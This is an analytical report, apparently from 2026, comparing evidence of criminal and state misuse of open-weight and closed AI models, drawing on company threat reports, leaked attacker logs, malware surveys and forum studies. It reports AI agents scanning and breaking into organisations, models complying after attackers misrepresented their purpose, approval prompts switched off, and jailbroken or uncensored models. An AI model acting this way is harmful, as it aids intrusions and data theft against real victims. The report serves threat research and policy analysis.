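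OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains seven case studies, covering two scams, an apparent attempt to recruit American officials, and four influence operations. OpenAI estimated that one of the scams, a fake dating agency run from Cambodia, was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Most of the evidence came from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it could not verify their claims.

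OpenAI had better evidence about the reach of propaganda because it could search for the text online. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven posts with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each under a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000, a difference OpenAI attributed mainly to the accounts' follower counts. OpenAI could not have seen this difference from logs of the model's output alone.

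OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covered two clusters of accounts, both probably run from China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity prices and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no engagement. OpenAI evidently selected these cases by theme, so they are weak evidence of how people usually misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered a wider range of misuse, with ten cases that included fake job applicants and comment spam.

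Google organises its two reports by hacking group and technique. The February edition covers the last quarter of 2025 and describes how groups backed by Iran, North Korea and China used Gemini to research targets, write messages to them and fix code. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google also found that attackers most often use AI as other customers do, for research and troubleshooting.

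| Report | Period | What it counts or describes | How the company chose cases | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 banned accounts and 13,873 actions | Hacking-related bans with enough detail to classify | Less well-documented bans and all other harms |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | Operations in seven harm areas | The most notable and novel | Typical misuse |
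| OpenAI, February 2026 | No fixed period | Seven case studies | No stated rule | Other disrupted operations |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | No fixed period | Two clusters of accounts | Campaigns about American AI and technology policy | Misuse on other subjects |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | October to December 2025 | Hacking groups, malware and techniques | No stated rule | Number of accounts |
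| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Since the February report | Hacking groups, malware and techniques | No stated rule | Number of accounts |

Only Guru and colleagues give a selection rule that another company could copy. But they treat each account as one "actor", which is awkward because one person or group can use many accounts. In Anthropic's September report, one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and two linked Iranian surveillance units shared 16.

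The choice of unit matters even more when distillation is included. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which it accuses of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning. Counted by messages, that one operation is far larger than the dating apps, whose personas exchanged 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

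Anthropic came closest to a systematic search in biology. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served both medicine and weapons. A search over a fixed period and a defined group is much more informative than a set of striking cases, though Anthropic did not say how many accounts it searched.

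### A floor for closed-model misuse

These reports give a minimum figure for closed-model misuse. One company judged that users of at least 832 accounts had used a closed model for malicious hacking in one year. Some people using closed models also broke into real organisations and stole data. Closed models can therefore be seriously misused even though their developers can monitor them.

The figure counts accounts, not people, and depends on Anthropic's judgement of who deserved a ban. The true amount of closed-model misuse is probably much higher, because closed companies also fail to detect some of it. An attacker with a stolen key looks like the paying customer who owns it. Some users reach a model through resellers that pool many accounts. Anthropic also describes a platform that served life scientists in countries where Claude is not offered, and that hid the content of its requests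 by using a service that retained no data. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Refusals don't remove the need to look for misuse either. In one Iranian malware case, Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the purpose was harder to see. In a Chinese surveillance case, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. A company learns about such compliance only if it reviews the account afterward.

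The six reports provide no basis for comparison with open-weight models. Their contents would be much the same if self-hosted misuse were a tenth as common as misuse of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, or ten times as common.

### Where open-weight models appear in the reports

A closed-model company learns about the use of open-weight models when one of its own customers mentions it. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts tied to two Chinese hacking groups that had asked ChatGPT for help with server administration, software and networks. Some of their requests were for help installing models such as DeepSeek locally, according to OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025). OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the groups abilities they could not have got from public sources.

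OpenAI's February 2026 report describes one user's activity in more detail. In October 2025, the user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was plainly the same campaign. Other reports the user brought to ChatGPT described 300 people working on influence operations in a single province, and trials there of locally run AI models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

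OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used those models. It found hashtags and images online that matched the plan and had very few views, but it did not think its own models had made them. Open-weight models, another closed model, or people may have produced the material. The case still entered the public record as a misuse of ChatGPT, which had refused to do the planning but had edited the paperwork.

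Anthropic's September report describes two similar cases. A consultant who probably worked in Bamako, Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban interrupted the design work but didn't stop the surveillance. In the other case, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences, with a default scenario set in Taiwan, and connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't name either local model, but both were probably open-weight, since closed developers seldom give users their weights.

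In both cases, the user built a system with a closed model and ran it, or prepared to run it, with a local one. This would make sense for a state agency, which might want the best available coding model but not want to send its intelligence files to an American company. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic found them only because the users built the systems with Claude.

Many users combine several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) noted that the company was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to do so. The life-science platform described by Anthropic used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and the platform's developer later added other, more permissive models. Anthropic does not say whether any of these models were open-weight.

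Google found one case that it could not tie to any model. Criminals planning a large-scale attack had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool, which let them bypass its two-factor login check. Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. The code had a tidy, textbook-like layout, unusually full explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini and did not name another candidate. This was the first such exploit that Google had identified in an attacker's possession. Because the model is unknown, the case cannot be counted as misuse of either an open-weight or a closed model.

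Google's February report describes criminals misusing DeepSeek, a hosted open-weight service, along with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They got the chatbots to write realistic instructions for fixing common computer problems, with a malicious command included as the solution. They published the conversations through the chatbots' own sharing feature and bought advertisements to bring victims to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group could identify every service involved because a shared conversation sits on the chatbot's own website.

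Users are sometimes wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, showed them Claude's answers and kept the exchanges as training data. It attributes almost 300,000 relayed requests in ten days to Moonshot. In one instance, a user whom Anthropic thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse camera footage of a particular person. In another, engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau thought they were using DeepSeek.

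Anyone who interviewed those users or examined their computers would have recorded misuse of a hosted open-weight model, although Anthropic says Claude handled the requests. The opposite error is also possible, because a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" that led to a different model, while its software stole the customers' passwords. These services, like the wrappers Google found in criminal markets, make a brand name poor evidence of which model was used.

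### Do open-weight developers publish anything similar?

The six reports cite no account by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI or Mistral of misuse on their own hosted services. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since American investigators might have little reason to cite one, especially if it appeared only in Chinese. Meta does publish threat reports, and OpenAI draws on one from 2023, but that report covers a Chinese propaganda network on Meta's social platforms, not misuse of Meta's open-weight models.

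Some of these companies apparently have the records they would need to look for misuse. If Anthropic's allegations are right, Moonshot saved at least some of its customers' exchanges, and Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, saved full requests and responses from its MiMo models. A company that can store and sort conversations for training could also search them for malware and fraud.

It therefore matters whether these developers publish no misuse reports or publish reports that others don't cite. If they investigate misuse but don't publish their findings, part of the apparent difference between open-weight and closed models is a difference in disclosure. New rules or a change of policy could correct that, but the reports would still not cover self-hosted use.

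### Why companies publish, and what they hold back

Each case in a threat report shows the public that the company's product helped a criminal or a spy, and the details may show attackers how they were caught. A company that published its total number of bans would invite comparison with its rivals, and the one that had searched hardest might look the worst. All three companies therefore have a reason to publish stories about operations they stopped rather than a full set of figures.

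Some omissions are better justified. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries and most details of the organisms and techniques. It does not claim that the scientists intended any harm, and identifying them could have put them at risk. Without those details, readers have to take its description of the cases largely on trust.

Companies also have much to gain from publishing. They can warn other firms, help police, and show governments that they are paying attention. They can also expect other companies to share findings in return. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan influence operation described in its September report, and Meta gave OpenAI the lead for a Russian campaign in Africa.

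The reports also promote the companies' products and policies. Anthropic stresses that, apart from one distillation case, it found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have its strongest safeguards. This may be evidence that the safeguards work, but Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public, so few criminals would have had the chance to misuse it. The September report also accuses Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, whose open-weight models compete with Claude.

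OpenAI's June report covers campaigns involving criticism of the data centres its business depends on and false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. It presents OpenAI's work as "democratic AI" under attack from an authoritarian state. But OpenAI conceded that the campaigns had little effect, and Anthropic described several failures of its own safeguards. Companies interested only in publicity would probably have left both out.

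Closed-model companies have published only thin evidence that criminals prefer open-weight models, although they would benefit commercially from such evidence and might be expected to publish whatever they had. It consists mostly of users' own remarks about models that the companies could not observe. OpenAI did not argue the point even when it had a chance to. It described Chinese operators' use of American AI to attack American AI as "ironic", given earlier evidence that such teams favour locally run Chinese models, but said it was in no position to determine why they had done so.

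## Attacks and malware traced by outside investigators

Outside investigators start from the damage an attacker did or from files the attacker left behind. They examine victims' computers, copy servers that attackers forgot to protect, and collect malware from public scanning sites. Because this work doesn't depend on a model's developer looking for misuse, it can reveal open-weight cases that companies with closed models never see and closed-model cases that those companies missed.

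All of this evidence has gaps. Investigators can tell from a victim's computer what an attacker did to it, but seldom which model the attacker had consulted. They can identify a model from malware only if the malware contacts the model while running or its author left traces in the code. A leaked server can hold whole conversations between an attacker and a model, but only careless attackers leak servers. Most of the detailed cases from 2026 come from such leaks.

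### An autonomous DeepSeek agent, and thefts by hand

In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its investigation of a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai. The hacker had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a free framework for AI agents from Nous Research, and sent it orders over Telegram. DeepSeek chose targets, looked for published attack code and assessed the results, while Hermes Agent ran the commands.

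The hacker sent requests directly to DeepSeek's own service rather than self-hosting a model, so this was hosted use of an open-weight model. Unit 42 doesn't mention any action by DeepSeek against the account.

The recovered session dates from 7 May. The hacker set an initial task, and Unit 42 could recover no later instructions. DeepSeek first looked for servers running a program for building AI applications. It found 84, and one ran a vulnerable version, but that server's settings blocked the attack. DeepSeek then compared ten families of software by how many installations were visible online and chose a workflow-automation program with about 647,000, some 25,000 of them in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a page that anyone could use without logging in, but DeepSeek found no such page on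 those three systems or on the 50 or more others it scanned before the record ends.

The agent therefore did not break into any systems. Unit 42 says the attack failed only narrowly, because systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. It also estimates that DeepSeek took minutes to do target analysis that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand.

The hacker had more success working by hand. With conventional scripts and known flaws in other products, they took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. They also went back to a Malaysian government body over several days. Unit 42's count of more than 460 targets includes both manual and autonomous attempts, so it doesn't measure what DeepSeek did. The count may also be too low, since the hacker deleted one list of targets before Unit 42 saw the files.

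Unit 42's summary doesn't clearly separate the agent's work from the hacker's manual work. Unit 42 says there that the agent's research led the agent to seven higher-value flaws, but the detailed list attributes attempts on only two products to the agent. The other five entries are manual work, including one piece of attack code that the hacker copied and never ran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* repeated the summary's version and wrongly described Hermes Agent as one of DeepSeek's models. It also opens by saying that the hacker used Chinese and Western models to compromise systems, although the Western models' known role was very small.

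For Claude Code, that part was ten log entries over three sessions. They contain connection tests, checks on which model was active and one request to install software. Claude received no attack request to refuse in those sessions.

The role of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is harder to assess because Unit 42 recovered no conversations with it. The hacker had set it to limit the records it kept, but had also given it full access to folders where they developed attack code, and Unit 42 notes a correlation between those folders and the campaigns that succeeded. If a model did help with the thefts, it may have been OpenAI's closed one. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. Those are the only confirmed refusals in this case. Unit 42 infers that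 the hacker settled on DeepSeek as the most permissive model, though price and ease of access from China could also explain the choice.

Unit 42 learned all this because the agent made a mistake. In response to a command over Telegram, Hermes Agent started a file server from the hacker's home folder instead of a separate one. That exposed access keys, scripts, target lists and the agent's own logs on the open internet. The hacker had otherwise been careful, emptying folders after use. Without the agent's mistake, the victims might have discovered the thefts but found no sign that AI was involved.

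### Break-ins with Claude and Codex

A more damaging operation used closed models. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how an attacker took over a server belonging to a friend of the research group and used it to attack others. Before cleaning the server, the friend copied the attacker's working folder, which held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and, to a limited extent, Codex, along with evidence that the attacker had breached at least 14 companies.

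The sessions included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents ran and the models' written reasoning, so OALABS could see how much of the work the models did. The attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude found exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote attack code and collected passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). In one session, Claude ranked the victims by how much ransom their data might fetch.

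The models' safeguards rarely interfered. Nine policy violations were recorded for Claude Opus 4.5 and one for GPT-5.2-Codex, or about one for every 100 sessions. The attacker had misrepresented the purpose of the work. Both models were at least a generation old by the time OALABS published, and newer ones might have refused more. OALABS thinks someone could probably repeat the attacks with a less restrictive model, such as the open-weight Kimi, but doesn't report testing this. If OALABS is right, the closed models gave the attacker little that wasn't available elsewhere.

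In February 2026 the attacker, who hadn't signed up for Claude, had copied an entire server from a web developer who used Claude Code for ordinary projects. The attacker's requests probably looked like an existing customer's, as with the stolen keys in Anthropic's own reports. The case became public only because someone whose server the attacker had hijacked knew malware researchers.

Other leaked servers show a similar pattern. In April, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) described one whose operator used Claude Code and another agent framework, OpenClaw, to support a mass attack on a flaw in widely used web software. The operator's system scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. The operator then sorted the victims and checked the stolen data.

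CrowdStrike found four previously unreported hacking groups that had left their AI systems open on web servers. One worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article on the research, reports that the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. The Spanish- and English-speaking group broke into at least 15 organisations. The Indonesian- and Russian-speaking groups showed less technical skill but compromised several targets.

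*Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat research team Talos, examines the largest collection of leaked conversations, taken from prompt logs that attackers accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers used "mostly closed AI models". One French-speaking hacker built a system that scanned 9,180 computers and took passwords and source code from 54 of them. Another person, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object only after it had written the basic tool.

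Talos' method probably helps explain why closed models dominate its findings. Talos collected logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and describes such logs as something cloud-based AI leaves behind. A hacker who used a local model through other software might have left different files in different places. The study is therefore poor evidence of how many attackers prefer closed models, though it is good evidence of how attackers use these tools and how often a false claim of permission got the models to comply, which Talos found across platforms.

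### When investigators find the software but not the model

An agent framework and the model behind it can come from different companies. In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found an open folder with 2,431 files from a campaign against governments and companies. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) compares the campaign with GTG-1002, the espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, but the two used Claude Code differently. In the campaign Hunt.io found, Claude Code ran commands and tracked sessions, while DeepSeek-v4-pro did the reasoning and wrote scripts.

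Users can connect Claude Code to another company's model. If the attackers did so here, Anthropic's models may never have received the requests. The attack plans came from an open-weight model, but a reader who saw only "Claude Code" in the headline could easily count this as misuse of a closed one.

The attackers broke into a Thai government system and copied employees' names and national identity numbers. They also took source code and credentials from an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints, and broke into systems at two Taiwanese companies. Hunt.io found scans of more than 5,890 government computers in ten countries, but scans only search for weaknesses, and the confirmed compromises are far fewer. The fake American government login pages in the folder were at various stages of completion, with no sign that anyone had used them. Hunt.io doesn't say whether the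 attackers used DeepSeek through a service or ran it themselves.

The model used in another Hunt.io case, an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance, is unknown. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, analysed 585 files that the attackers had left in three open folders in July. Hermes Agent had explored the ministry's network, searched its files and looked for ways to gain greater control. The attackers had switched off the human-approval prompts for risky commands.

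The attackers compromised several of the ministry's systems. The files don't show how they first got in, and Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that data had left the network. The ministry had not publicly acknowledged the intrusion when The Record published *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. The published research covers the attackers' servers, malware and part of the agent's configuration, but does not name a model.

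In three of the attacks, the name of the tool is not enough to show whether the attackers used an open-weight or a closed model. The attackers in Thailand used Hermes Agent, which works with models from many developers, including closed ones. Unit 42's hacker ran it with DeepSeek, but the attackers in Thailand may have used a different model. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an attack on Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies in which the operator combined Hermes Agent with OpenClaw. In December 2026, US officials told the New York Times that hackers with suspected ties to China had breached several American agencies with an AI-powered tool called Artex (AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)).

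Knowing one tool's traces can also skew what investigators find next. After the Thai case, Hunt.io searched its index of open folders for the place where Hermes Agent stores results and found 575 matches, many of which may be harmless. Such a search will tend to find more Hermes Agent cases and will miss attackers who used other tools.

### Did DeepSeek double Chinese hackers' attacks?

Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (August 2026) reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving tasks to AI. The figure comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm. If it is accurate, it would be one of the few measurements of how much an open-weight model adds to an attacker's output.

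NDTV's full story, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, gives no starting number, so the claim would fit a rise from 10 to 21 or from 1,000 to 2,100. It also gives no dates, no definition of an attack, and no explanation of how TeamT5 established when each group began using AI. The rise could also have come from TeamT5 getting better at spotting attacks, or from the groups hiring more people. To isolate the effect of AI, the firm would need to compare these groups over the same months with similar ones that had not adopted it.

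The link to DeepSeek in particular is weaker still. The researchers said they could not always identify the model, and the story credits a mix of open-weight models. But a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI*, attributes the doubling to DeepSeek alone and extends it to independent hackers, whom TeamT5's figure did not cover.

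TeamT5 has better evidence for the narrower claim that some state-linked groups use DeepSeek in real operations. It obtained scripts and logs showing such use. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write attack code, and Teleboyi used it to collect internet addresses and map a company's network. Another group, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that the researchers thought was probably DeepSeek. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, called DeepSeek "the AI of choice for Chinese hackers" because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards against hacking.

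The same story also describes attacks that used closed models. TeamT5 found that a group it calls Slime22 had used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. Another Taiwanese firm, CyCraft, found that a Chinese company had asked ChatGPT for help during an attack on a Western think tank. The company wanted to decrypt a message database it had stolen from an employee's computer. It had about ten people and sold hacking software to at least four groups.

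The researchers had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, although it is more powerful than DeepSeek's models. They think it costs too much for hackers to run. If they are right, attackers choose models based on price as well as capability and safeguards, and may not use the strongest open-weight model available.

### Malware that contacts a model

Malware that contacts a model while running, as HONESTCUE did with Gemini, gives investigators firmer evidence of which model an attacker used. The best-known open-weight example is LameHug, which Google calls PromptSteal and attributes to the Russian state group APT28. It prompts Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for short Windows commands, then runs them to find and copy data. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* reports that Google's analysts had seen LameHug in real operations.

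LameHug calls Qwen through Hugging Face's API, so this too is hosted use of an open-weight model. Running the 32-billion-parameter model on the victim's machine would be impractical because it is a very large download and needs far more computing power than most office computers have. Attackers could host a model on their own server, but using an existing service is easier.

Google found closed models in the same role. PromptFlux, which Google still considered experimental, sent Gemini hourly requests to rewrite the malware's code so that security products would not recognise it. A third program, QuietVault, steals developers' credentials and uses whatever AI tools the victim has already installed to search for more. The victim's choice of tools therefore determines the model, regardless of the attacker's preference.

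### Two surveys of AI-assisted malware

Two security firms have tried to look beyond single cases. Arctic Wolf searched several malware collections for files that showed signs of AI and found 22,331 between February 2025 and February 2026. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 started with 405 samples and checked how many had reached its customers.

Arctic Wolf searched files using patterns called YARA rules. Some rules matched habits common in AI-written code, such as very detailed comments or emoji, and one, for emoji in a certain type of Windows script, accounted for 30 per cent of the files. People also put emoji in scripts, so some of these authors may not have used AI. About 8 per cent of the files were built to call a model while running, and about 7 per cent contained a key for an AI service. These two groups would be the easiest to sort into open-weight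 and closed, but Arctic Wolf publishes no breakdown of them by provider.

Analysts reviewed 92 files by hand, and more than half had names beginning with "deepseek_". Arctic Wolf concluded that DeepSeek's R1 model had an "outsized influence" in the collection.

Arctic Wolf chose the 92 files partly to cover the main scripting languages, partly for unusual behaviour and partly for "distinctive attribution markers", so they were not a random sample. A filename containing a model's name is such a marker. The search rules seem a smaller problem. None of the ten published rules names DeepSeek, although one matches leftover traces of language models in general and might pick up the citation marks that DeepSeek inserts after a web search.

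This kind of selection can greatly inflate DeepSeek's share of the reviewed files. As a made-up example, suppose that 5 per cent of all the files had DeepSeek's name on them, and that analysts were 20 times as likely to pick one of those as any other file. DeepSeek's share of the reviewed files would be (0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent. The true share of all the files could be higher or lower than 5 per cent. The hand review establishes for certain only that at least 47 files, or 0.2 per cent of the whole collection, bore the name.

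DeepSeek's files may also be easier to recognise than other models'. Arctic Wolf thinks that authors kept the file names DeepSeek gave their code when exporting it. The code would carry no such label if the tool gave files neutral names or the author renamed them.

Arctic Wolf also links DeepSeek R1's release on 20 January 2025 to a surge in malware. Its monthly figures rise from 155 files in February to 1,441 in March and then stay between about 1,300 and 2,500. But they include no month before the release, so there is no earlier level to compare them with. Arctic Wolf cautions that the monthly counts are incomplete, and other AI tools were spreading during the same period.

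The surviving traces suggest use of DeepSeek's hosted chat service. They include exported filenames and web-search citations, which the service produces but the downloaded weights alone normally would not. If Arctic Wolf has interpreted the traces correctly, DeepSeek had the original conversations on its servers, and the hand-reviewed files provide little evidence about self-hosting.

Unit 42's survey is much smaller but more useful for judging harm. Only 12 of its 405 samples appeared on customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached. The number of AI-related samples in public collections is therefore a very poor guide to the number of attacks.

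Even some of the 12 have only a loose connection to AI. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe its makers wrote partly with a language model. One was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 included another file because it arrived alongside lures that used AI brands. The survey names no model for any of the 12, so its results can't be used to compare open-weight and closed models.

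The survey is also older than its title suggests. Unit 42's data from customers' computers covers December 2024 to June 2025, before every leaked-server case described here. The result of 12 in 405 may have been accurate for that period, but it doesn't show how much AI-assisted malware reached victims in 2026. The data covers only computers that run Palo Alto Networks' software, which the company says blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer.

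### What the cases add up to

| Case | Model | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Zhuhai (Unit 42) | DeepSeek in the autonomous part; possibly Codex in the manual part | DeepSeek's own service; Codex through an intermediary | No break-in by the agent; data theft from three organisations by hand |
| Hijacked server (OALABS Research) | Claude Opus 4.5, some GPT-5.2-Codex | Closed services, using a stolen copy of a developer's Claude Code | At least 14 companies breached |
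| Mass attack on web software (The DFIR Report) | Probably Claude, through Claude Code | Probably a closed service | More than 900 successful exploits |
| Four groups found by CrowdStrike (Bot Mutiny) | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Closed service for Claude; unknown for DeepSeek | Several targets compromised by each of at least three groups |
| Attacks on governments and companies (Hunt.io) | DeepSeek-v4-pro, run by Claude Code | Unknown | Thai and Afghan government systems and two Taiwanese companies compromised |
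| Thai finance ministry (Hunt.io and Diachenko) | Unknown | Unknown | Several systems compromised; no evidence of data theft |
| LameHug (Help Net Security) | Qwen2.5-Coder | Hugging Face's service | Active use by a Russian state group; number of victims unknown |
| Grimfengxi, Huapi and Teleboyi (NDTV) | DeepSeek, with some doubt about Huapi | Unknown | Attack code, an attack on an email system, and mapping of a company's network |
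| Slime22 (NDTV) | Claude | Closed service | Movement inside a Taiwanese technology company |
| Seller of hacking software (NDTV) | ChatGPT | Closed service | Help with decrypting stolen messages |

Four rows mainly involve open-weight models, four mainly involve closed ones, one is mixed, and one is unknown. Counting groups instead of rows changes the result, because TeamT5's three DeepSeek groups share one row and CrowdStrike's four groups share another. If all four of CrowdStrike's groups count as Claude users, eight groups used closed models and six used open-weight ones. Neither count is a rate, and nobody selected the cases to be representative. Some may also overlap with cases published elsewhere. For example, Trend Micro recovered an attacker's conversations with an AI agent during a campaign against six Mexican government bodies, and its account refers to a news report that may describe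 the same campaign.

Closed companies' threat reports leave out a substantial part of the documented misuse, as the table shows. Outside investigators found several operations in which DeepSeek or Qwen did much of the work, which supports Guerrero-Saade's view that open-weight misuse is larger than the published record suggests. But Claude and ChatGPT also appear often in evidence that their developers did not select, so company reporting doesn't fully explain their prominence.

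Most of the open-weight cases involve Chinese-speaking operators. These operators may prefer open-weight models, since DeepSeek handles Chinese well and Anthropic blocks its services from Chinese-controlled companies. The pattern may also reflect where investigators looked, because TeamT5 is Taiwanese and Hunt.io found one of its cases by following servers that other researchers had already linked to China.

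None of these cases clearly involves self-hosting. Investigators established how the attacker reached an open-weight model only in the Zhuhai and LameHug cases, and both attackers used a company's service. A leaked attack server could reveal a self-hosted model, because its configuration would point to a private address instead of a company's. The absence of such cases is therefore weak evidence that some capable attackers find hosted models convenient enough, even when a provider could read their requests. But a hacker who runs a model on a home computer, and uses it only to write code, would leave no trace of the model on an attack server.

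## Criminal markets, exposed servers and models with refusals removed

People who misuse a self-hosted model leave no record with its developer, but they may leave traces elsewhere. Some ask for help on forums, buy tools from criminal sellers, leave a server open to the internet, or download a model with its refusals removed from a public website. Researchers have counted all these traces, but none of the counts measures misuse itself. The server scans and download counts also cover only open-weight models, so they can't show by themselves whether people misuse open-weight or closed models more.

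### What offenders discuss

BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, analysed over 7,400 underground posts about AI in *Dark AI* (2026). More than 77 per cent concerned ways around the restrictions on public models. Another 22 per cent concerned uncensored models, which answer requests that ordinary models refuse, and about 1 per cent concerned using AI throughout an attack.

BI.ZONE's "public models" are the well-known ones, and some of them are open-weight, so these figures don't mean that offenders prefer closed models by more than three to one. BI.ZONE links a surge of posts in December 2025 and January 2026 to new releases that included the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 as well as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. It found that about 30 per cent of the uncensored products were public models with a jailbreak built in, and 70 per cent were retrained open-source models.

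Forums also over-represent offenders whose models refuse, since they have more reason to ask for help than those whose models comply. Well-guarded models therefore probably make up a larger share of the discussion than of actual misuse. Many of the posts may also describe failures, since BI.ZONE found that code from jailbroken models usually contained errors and wouldn't run.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) counted how often forum users mentioned each model during 2025. ChatGPT got six and a half times as many mentions as the runner-up. The open-weight families DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mistral were also in the top ten. CrowdStrike says on its web page for the report that the mentions were "in criminal forums", but it says in the report itself that non-criminal users took part in the discussions.

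CrowdStrike attributes ChatGPT's lead mainly to its general popularity. Forum users also often call any language model "ChatGPT", and mentions rose when a company released a new version or a service went down. The count therefore gives a complaint about an outage the same weight as a plan for fraud. Mentions also don't show whether someone used a company's service or ran the model themselves. CrowdStrike describes DeepSeek as self-hosted, but the Zhuhai hacker whom Unit 42 investigated sent requests to DeepSeek's own service.

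*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) gives a better idea of what offenders do with these models because it draws on a much larger archive, with more than 100 million forum and chat posts from over 15 years. It found that offenders had mostly adopted mainstream products, and that the importance of "Dark AI", meaning jailbroken models that teach people to hack, was overstated. Skilled offenders used AI to check code and look things up, as other programmers do. Beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than AI. AI had the largest effects on work that offenders had already automated, such as running social media bots, manipulating search results and some romance scams.

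Hughes and colleagues use "mainstream" to mean products not designed for crime, which could include a popular open-weight model. Their study leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime, so it doesn't cover groups like the Chinese state-linked ones that TeamT5 found using DeepSeek. The study is good evidence that models built for crime matter less than their advertising suggests, but it doesn't show how ordinary offenders divide their use between open-weight and closed models.

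Forums may also be getting less informative. The security company Flashpoint reports that offenders increasingly run AI tools on their own machines and have less need to find help or services in public. If so, forum counts will miss more and more open-weight misuse. But Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives no figure for how many offenders have done this, and its evidence comes from forums and chat channels, which reveal little about what people do after they leave. Flashpoint also found more than 22 million illicit posts about AI in the first half of 2026, around 3,000 times as many as BI.ZONE analysed, but its total includes advertisements, which sellers post in bulk.

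### What criminal sellers supply

Criminal AI products often run on someone else's model, as Google found with the wrapper Xanthorox. Hultquist (2026) writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Xanthorox also relied on open-source servers. These servers only connect a model to other software, so they don't make Xanthorox an open-weight case.

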